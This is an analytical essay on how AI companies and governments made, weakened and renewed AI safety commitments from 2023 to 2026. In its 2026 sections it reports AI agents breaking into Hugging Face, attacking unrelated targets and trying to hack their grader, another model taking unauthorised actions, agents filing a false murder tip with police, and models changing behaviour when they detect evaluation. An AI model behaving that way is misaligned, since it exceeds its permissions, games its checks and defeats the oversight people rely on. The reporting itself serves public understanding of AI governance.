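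Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check whether companies had kept the eight commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. They then searched the public documents of all 16 companies up to the end of 2024, and gave a company a point for each question where they found enough evidence that the answer was yes. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%.

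The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. That is about 8 of 48 possible points, from three questions for each of 16 companies. Five companies accounted for all the points earned, and the other eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, got none.

A company could have kept its word and still scored low. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a firm with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Some of the eleven hardly develop models, so they have few weights to guard. A company could also have scored well by exaggerating, because Wang and colleagues used only what the companies said about themselves and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

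The scores also come from a single date, so they cannot show whether companies tried harder in 2023, when federal regulation seemed closer, or would have done the same things without promising anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise and require companies to publicly report what they have done, perhaps after six months. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had a similar weakness in its first decade, when members assessed themselves.

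### How a pause commitment worked

The White House commitments did not require anyone to stop building a model. Two months later, Anthropic (2023) went further in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

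Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stronger protection against misuse and theft if tests suggested that a new model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon. If that protection wasn't ready, managers could approve a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, they would replace the model with a weaker one or delete its weights. The company would not train any model of equal or greater capability until the required security was in place.

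Anthropic expected these last steps to be rare. The commitment was mainly meant to give managers a reason to build safeguards early, because late safeguards would delay the product. Anthropic (2026) reports that this worked for its third safety level, which it put into effect in May 2025 after developing filters that block dangerous requests and answers. But the company also slightly relaxed the standard that month. According to Anthropic's log of changes (2026), the security requirement had previously exempted only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now exempted sophisticated insiders more generally.

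OpenAI made a comparable promise in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. Its staff would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. The company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

### What the companies changed

Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in two steps. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival with inadequate safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped the general commitment in version 3.0 and promised delays only in specific competitive situations.

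| Version | When Anthropic would delay or stop | What a careless rival would change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for a model | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Until the required security was in place | Anthropic might lower its safeguards, but would admit the overall risk and press for regulation |
| February 2026 | If it had a clear lead, or if all close rivals had strong safeguards and its own were weaker | Unless it had a clear lead, Anthropic would have no duty to delay |

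Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the commitments in the last row apply to models that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Suppose Anthropic has such a model and two rivals are a few months behind, one careful and one careless. Anthropic has not promised to wait in this case, because it has no clear lead and not all of its rivals have strong safeguards. It does promise to delay when this would put it at little disadvantage, either because nobody could overtake it soon or because its rivals are accepting similar burdens. Like the promise between the two chemical firms, this works only if each side can tell what the other is doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in.

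Parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including those it uses only internally. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress on them, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

OpenAI's changes are harder to classify. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The accompanying announcement introduced an escape clause, under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported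 that critics objected to the clause at the time, but these conditions would make it somewhat burdensome to use, as a good escape clause needs to be.

OpenAI also made a less conspicuous change to its threshold for AI that does AI research. In 2023, it counted a model as critical if the model could do such research entirely by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. Since 2025, the model must be a superhuman research scientist, or must cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. The new threshold appears to be much higher, so OpenAI's promise to halt would apply later.

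Anthropic moved a similar threshold. Its old policy required a detailed case that the risks were under control once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that its latest model had not reached this point but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with one it had previously placed a step higher, a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. It had meanwhile begun publishing reports on whether its newest models might sabotage the company's work, which addressed some of the same risks.

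### Promises kept on paper

A company can also leave its policy unchanged but not apply it. Brittney Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects examples from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks when companies change or violate these policies.

xAI wrote that it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a standard test. A week later, it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to models meant for coding. Google had promised new evaluations for any update that made a model materially more capable. In February 2026, it released an updated mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and initially said that the older evaluations covered it. Google later said it had run additional ones, but did not say so until the group asked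 again.

In the same month, OpenAI released a coding model that it rated as having high ability in cybersecurity. Critics thought this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods. This reading is possible but strained, because the framework lists the safeguards for large-scale internal use without making such autonomy a condition, although it does mention autonomy when explaining the risk.

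One critical group raised all of these disputes, and it has not shown that a release harmed anyone. But they have the same cause as the warehouse dispute in the port town, because the people who gain from a lenient reading of a commitment also decide what it means.

In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute is a non-profit that has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk. Its seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral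 failed. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of how companies develop AI, so high grades would have been surprising. Their claim about pause commitments is less a matter of opinion. Anthropic's own documents confirm it. OpenAI's documents, at least in the 2025 text, show that its commitment was "weakened" but not "eliminated".

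### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic gave three main reasons for version 3.0. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company could not meet the highest safety requirements by itself. Anthropic cited the example of security against the most capable states, a level that the research institute RAND considers "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

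Many outsiders who follow the company closely saw this as a broken promise, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were also critical at first but became more positive. They point out that the escape clause had always made the old commitment conditional, though Anthropic had let people believe it was binding. They think the company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and then used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, partly because using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk it was adding.

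That argument is persuasive about candour but less so about the contents of the new policy. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic could have made less demanding promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing very capable models. They also argue that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it.

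The new laws did little to stop any of this. California's act binds developers only to the framework they publish under it, which need not be their most demanding one. Shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate legal framework, while stating that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Even for a clear violation, the maximum fine in California is $1 million. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching a rate of $20 billion a year in early 2026, at which it would take in $1 million in less than half an hour.

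### The summer of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most capable AI. The Asharq Al-Awsat headline "Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development" overstates this, since the company also warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that leading companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. They asked the US government to support an international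 effort to develop the tools that would make pacing possible, but they did not ask any company to slow down.

An example of what they feared occurred that same month. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, which had earlier counted the companies' safety frameworks, investigated. Citing that investigation, Amodei (2026) described the agents in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the grader evaluating their performance.

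The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei warned against dismissing it for that reason. He wrote that a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could have been catastrophic, and that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. Amodei sells AI, but his forecast is not obviously self-serving. He acknowledged that similar, less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

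Both companies then paused some of their training, which their critics had doubted they would ever do. OpenAI had paused some of its advanced training by 19 August. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called this a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), although several of the company's senior safety staff had recently left. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that it did so after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

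Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. This was a real sacrifice, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that neither company was stopping development altogether.

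### The endorsements of September 12

Amodei published his essay on the morning of 12 September. Within nine hours, the heads of three rival companies had endorsed it on social media, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

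Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. It would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's, who would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law might prevent this. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

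Embedded evaluators would address the main weakness that Wang and colleagues found, because outsiders would no longer have to rely on what a company chose to publish. But evaluators alone do not slow development. None of the endorsements included a limit on speed or a date, so nobody could later show that a company had gone too fast. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said their statements were otherwise just a bid to shape regulation in their favour.

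Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. He also outlined a law that would include speed limits, and wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow parts of it voluntarily. He still opposed a pause, because he thought it would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and that companies could build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

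In the same essay, Amodei wrote that everything was happening faster and that AI was surpassing human abilities in one domain after another. He called this the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and repeated that developers needed to slow down.

This did not violate the September endorsements, which allowed progress to continue. Companies had probably started work on some models well before September, so a slowdown in training might not show up for months. Still, one of the four rival leaders who had endorsed a slower pace was describing a faster one two months later.

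### Why the promises had weakened

Declining fear of AI explains little of the earlier retreat, because both companies loosened their promises while warning that danger was close. In the April 2025 framework that accompanied its escape clause, OpenAI wrote that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it wrote that it could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risks from its models were low. Some smaller changes reflected a lower estimate of danger. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that a model's early ability to copy itself and survive on its own did not require its third level of safeguards. But neither company defended its weaker pause commitment by citing a lower estimate of danger.

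Uncertainty about where the danger begins probably mattered more, as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. A company that has promised to stop at an uncertain threshold has a strong motive to decide that it has not reached it. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he regarded it as a reason to change the policy.

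A weaker threat of regulation is a better explanation than falling fear of AI, and it could have worked in two ways. Companies may have promised less because they no longer had to satisfy legislators. The White House commitments were partly a step towards legislation, and President Trump later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, although the companies' commitments stayed in place. Anthropic says instead that it wanted regulation to bind its rivals, and that without it a strict promise became harder to keep. On either account, promises would weaken when federal regulation looked unlikely, so the timing cannot show which is right. The new state laws complicate both accounts. California's took effect at the start of January 2026, nearly eight weeks before version 3.0, but it was too mild to threaten companies much or to restrain their competitors.

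Competition is the explanation with the most direct support. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes the company citing "heightened competition" as well as the lack of regulation. Such statements are weak evidence, because people usually prefer to blame their competitors, but the wording of the policies also supports this explanation. OpenAI's escape clause and Anthropic's new commitments both make safeguards depend on what rivals do, which a company that had stopped worrying about AI would have had little reason to do. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost.

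In the model of the two chemical firms, a promise can fail even as the danger grows. Suppose that each careless firm adds an expected yearly loss of 8 for itself and another 8 for its neighbour, and that safeguards cost each firm 10. If both firms use safeguards, each spends 10 to avoid a loss of 16, so a promise between them can hold. If the danger doubles but the cost of safeguards rises to 40, each spends 40 to avoid a loss of 32, and both would rather drop the safeguards. AI companies had far more revenue to lose by pausing in 2026 than in 2023. Their calculation leaves out most of the people who would suffer from an AI disaster, just as the chemical firms' calculation leaves out the nearby town, so a pause could be too expensive for the companies and still be worthwhile for everyone else.

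Events after alarm returned also fit this account, though not perfectly. If competition had been the obstacle, frightened companies should have asked for rules that bind everyone while still refusing to promise a long stop alone. In July their employees asked for tools to bind every company, and in September Amodei asked for such rules. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July still contained the refusal to commit unilaterally to its recommendations for the industry. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training that summer, before any rule required their rivals to do the same. Frightened companies will evidently accept some disadvantage alone, at least for a few weeks. Fear of legislators may also have helped by September, when Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections and Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first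 might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown.

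## Governments' AI safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because no government would hold its rivals to the same standard. Governments had made many AI safety commitments by then, but few bound companies. Some were orders or declarations that leaders could abandon without a vote, and others were laws that had barely taken effect.

These commitments faced their first real test in 2025, when the United States and several other governments began to treat AI mainly as a race to win, although the danger had not shrunk. In 2026 alarm returned and governments made new commitments, though some were no more legally binding than the earlier ones.

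### The American order of 2023

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, created the first federal duties aimed at frontier developers. Companies had to tell the government when they planned very large training runs, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* explained. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which California later used too. Companies also had to report how they protected their model weights and what they found when they attacked their own models. Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents demand information from industry.

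President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the regulation when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked the order that day, and developers no longer had to share their results. Repealing a finished regulation would usually have taken months.

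Three days later, Trump signed a replacement. It required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) summarised as sustaining American dominance in AI. That is narrower than the description in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, which says the order told officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

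Much survived this review. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published guidance on managing the risks of generative AI. That guidance stayed available. Biden's rules for the government's own use of AI survived in revised form, and the April 2025 version still required agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and test any system that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. But companies were free to ignore the guidance, and the rules for agencies did not apply to them. The duty to report training runs, which gave officials information they could not easily get elsewhere, did end.

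The US government began asking for early access to models again in 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that lets officials vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. According to Newsday (2026), he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls this a full circle, but the return is incomplete because Biden's order required companies to report, while Trump's depends on their consent.

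The new reviews are also hard for outsiders to follow. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for classified tests of AI models. Three months after Trump signed it, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still calling on him to publish the framework for the reviews. If a company quietly stopped taking part, the public might never find out. Secrecy made it easier for Truman to end nuclear sharing with Britain in 1946, and it could make these reviews easier to abandon.

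### Summits and institutes

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Britain's technology secretary as saying that the companies had also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Also in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared proposals, in time for the next summit, on when a model's risks become severe.

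That summit took place in Paris in February 2025 and produced no such thresholds. Its declaration was mostly about access to AI, jobs and energy, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The shift away from safety had begun before Trump won the election, when France named the meeting the AI Action Summit and broadened its agenda. India called the next one, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

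No government has repealed the Bletchley Declaration, but it contains almost nothing that could be repealed. The promise about thresholds lapsed. The scientific review of AI risks that came out of Bletchley, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, did last, and its full reports appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Unlike the promise about thresholds, the review had a staff, a budget and a deadline.

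Britain and the United States also each created an AI safety institute around the time of Bletchley to test advanced models. In February 2025, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not deal with bias or free speech. In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers as part of the center's work.

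Both governments dropped the word "safety" but kept the work most relevant to a catastrophe, which comes close to the symbolic dismantling that Bauer and colleagues describe. The British institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026, and in December it warned that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Neither institute can block a release, so companies give up little by cooperating.

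### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

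In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under California's act.

The EU has postponed other parts of the act. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay, and the EU's legislators agreed the next year to move the date to December 2027. The rules for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028. The Commission argued mainly that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. It also wanted to cut costs for European firms, which many politicians thought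 were falling behind American and Chinese ones. Neither reason depends on a lower estimate of the danger, and the duties on frontier models began on time.

The fate of a related proposal suggests how much the legal form mattered. In 2022, the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The directive had not become law by February 2025, when the Commission announced plans to withdraw it. The Commission could do that by itself, but it needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments to delay parts of the AI Act, and those parts were postponed rather than repealed.

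### State laws and attempts to displace them

American states moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the safety frameworks described earlier and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt. It also protects employees who report dangers.

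New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is now at most $1 million, as in California. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for these developers.

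Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, which start in 2028.

Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. A president cannot repeal a state law, so in December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) justifies the order as protection from "an inconsistent and costly compliance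 regime". The White House (2026) later proposed a national law to override the state ones, but Congress had not enacted it by July 2026, when Illinois added another state law.

States have also begun to act on AI incidents. In November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Courts will probably take years to decide whether to accept such claims.

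### The White House Accord

The federal government's most prominent response to the alarm of 2026 was another pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 29 September, Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives, and he and six of them signed the accord. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump prefers the term to "artificial intelligence". The six executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

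The accord is only 308 words long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including four practices for companies that train and release frontier models:

1. Monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, especially around cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that it does not hack into other systems.
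2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board of directors oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the outside auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. This could be important, because Amodei had warned that competition law might prevent rivals from agreeing on safety standards. The president's signature may make the companies less afraid of that law, though it does not exempt them from it.

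The accord reads partly as advice and partly as a promise. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that it only suggests what companies "should" do, but the signatories also wrote that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone required it. The accord is therefore stronger in one respect than the companies' 2023 commitments to the Biden White House, which were to last only until regulation replaced them, though it is weaker in most other respects. The 2023 commitments included public reports on what models could do, and the accord has no comparable requirement. It also sets no deadlines or consequences for a breach. On future legislation, the signatories wrote only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

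Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step but just "a start", and Amodei described it as a way "to win safely". NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor, who thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. Eastland sees a less obvious gain in the president's endorsement of outside evaluation through the accord, even though his officials had distrusted the groups best placed to evaluate AI models. They distrusted these groups because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down.

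Critics objected mainly that companies would still be judging themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). According to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), law professor Kimberlee Weatherall told the BBC that companies could "define what counts as safety". The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports that David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was no substitute for hard law.

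Weatherall's objection applies even to the outside audits. An auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. Responsible Care's auditors had the same problem with chemical firms' pollution targets. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. Unlike chemical plants, recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Even an honest audit may therefore find controls working better than they do in normal use.

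In the weeks after the signing, the administration's position became less clear. The Federal Trade Commission said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over possible dangers to consumers. When Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about a murder to a police website, the White House said that reporting and fixing such incidents was "not optional". But it did not answer directly when asked how it would monitor compliance with the accord. Companies may therefore fear punishment for hiding an incident, but they have little idea what would count as breaking the four practices.

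### Washington and Beijing

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between the United States and China. Officials met in Geneva the following May but held no second round before Biden left office. When the two presidents met in November 2024, they affirmed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

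After Trump and Xi held a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a new dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Without a quick explanation from Washington, officials in Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. The channel would help only if each side believed what the other told it, and neither government has publicly shown that the channel works.

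The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the broadest claim, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would be much broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Either government could therefore deny having agreed to it, or interpret "involved" as it liked.

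Rivalry continued alongside the talks. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China.

### Did law last longer?

| Measure | Legal form | What happened from 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report large training runs | Executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Ended, with voluntary reviews since June 2026 |
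| Bletchley and Seoul promises by governments | Declarations | Later summits turned to other subjects | Never revoked, but no shared thresholds |
| British AI institute | Government body | New name and narrower remit | Still testing models before release |
| EU duties on frontier models | Statute | Began on time in August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Statute | Postponed before they applied | Due from December 2027 |
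| California's SB 53 | Statute | Passed after federal priorities changed | In force |
| New York and Illinois acts | Statutes | Passed after federal priorities changed | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Pledge | Signed in September 2026 | No enforcement |

The clearest comparison is between the American duty to report large training runs and the EU's duties on frontier models. Both were adopted before 2025 and applied to roughly the same companies. Trump ended the American duty on the first day of his second term, while the European duties took effect seven months later as planned.

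But the United States had also changed its governing party, while the EU had kept the same Commission president. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, so Trump would probably have tried to undo it whatever its legal form. If it had been a statute, he would have needed Congress to repeal it, and 99 senators declined to block state AI laws even though his party held the majority. That suggests he could have failed, though senators who opposed a ban on state laws might not have defended a federal duty.

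Legislatures also tend to pass laws where support is already strong. California and the EU may have kept their rules because their voters and politicians wanted them, and that support would then explain both why the rules became law and why they lasted. There are too few cases to separate the effect of legal form from the effect of political support. The postponed European rules show that a statute can weaken without a change of government, particularly before companies have spent money on complying with it.

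The events of 2025 also did not show what happens when people stop being afraid. In Pew Research Center surveys, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2025, but governments changed how much weight they gave those concerns compared with growth and competition with China. The state laws are even newer. California's had been in force for eleven months by December 2026, and alarm was rising for nearly all of that time. Companies also had little reason to campaign against fines they could easily afford. The Illinois audits may be the first state requirement expensive enough for companies to fight, and they are still more than a year away.

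## Whether AI commitments would outlast the alarm behind them

Alarm about AI rose for most of 2026, so nobody has yet seen how the newest safety commitments would fare in a calmer period. Any answer is a forecast, based on what happened to earlier commitments and on how AI differs from earlier threats. The argument for expecting reversal has three premises:

1. Current AI safety commitments rest on perceived danger.
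2. Perceived danger can fall even if the real danger does not.
3. Most of these commitments lack the features that preserved earlier ones after a threat had faded.

If all three are true, most current commitments would probably end in substance once people became less afraid, although many would remain on paper.

### Do the commitments depend on fear?

Fear of AI has not been enough to sustain demanding promises, since companies weakened their pause commitments while warning that the danger was growing. Fear may still be necessary, though. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that TechCrunch linked this pause to a series of security incidents.

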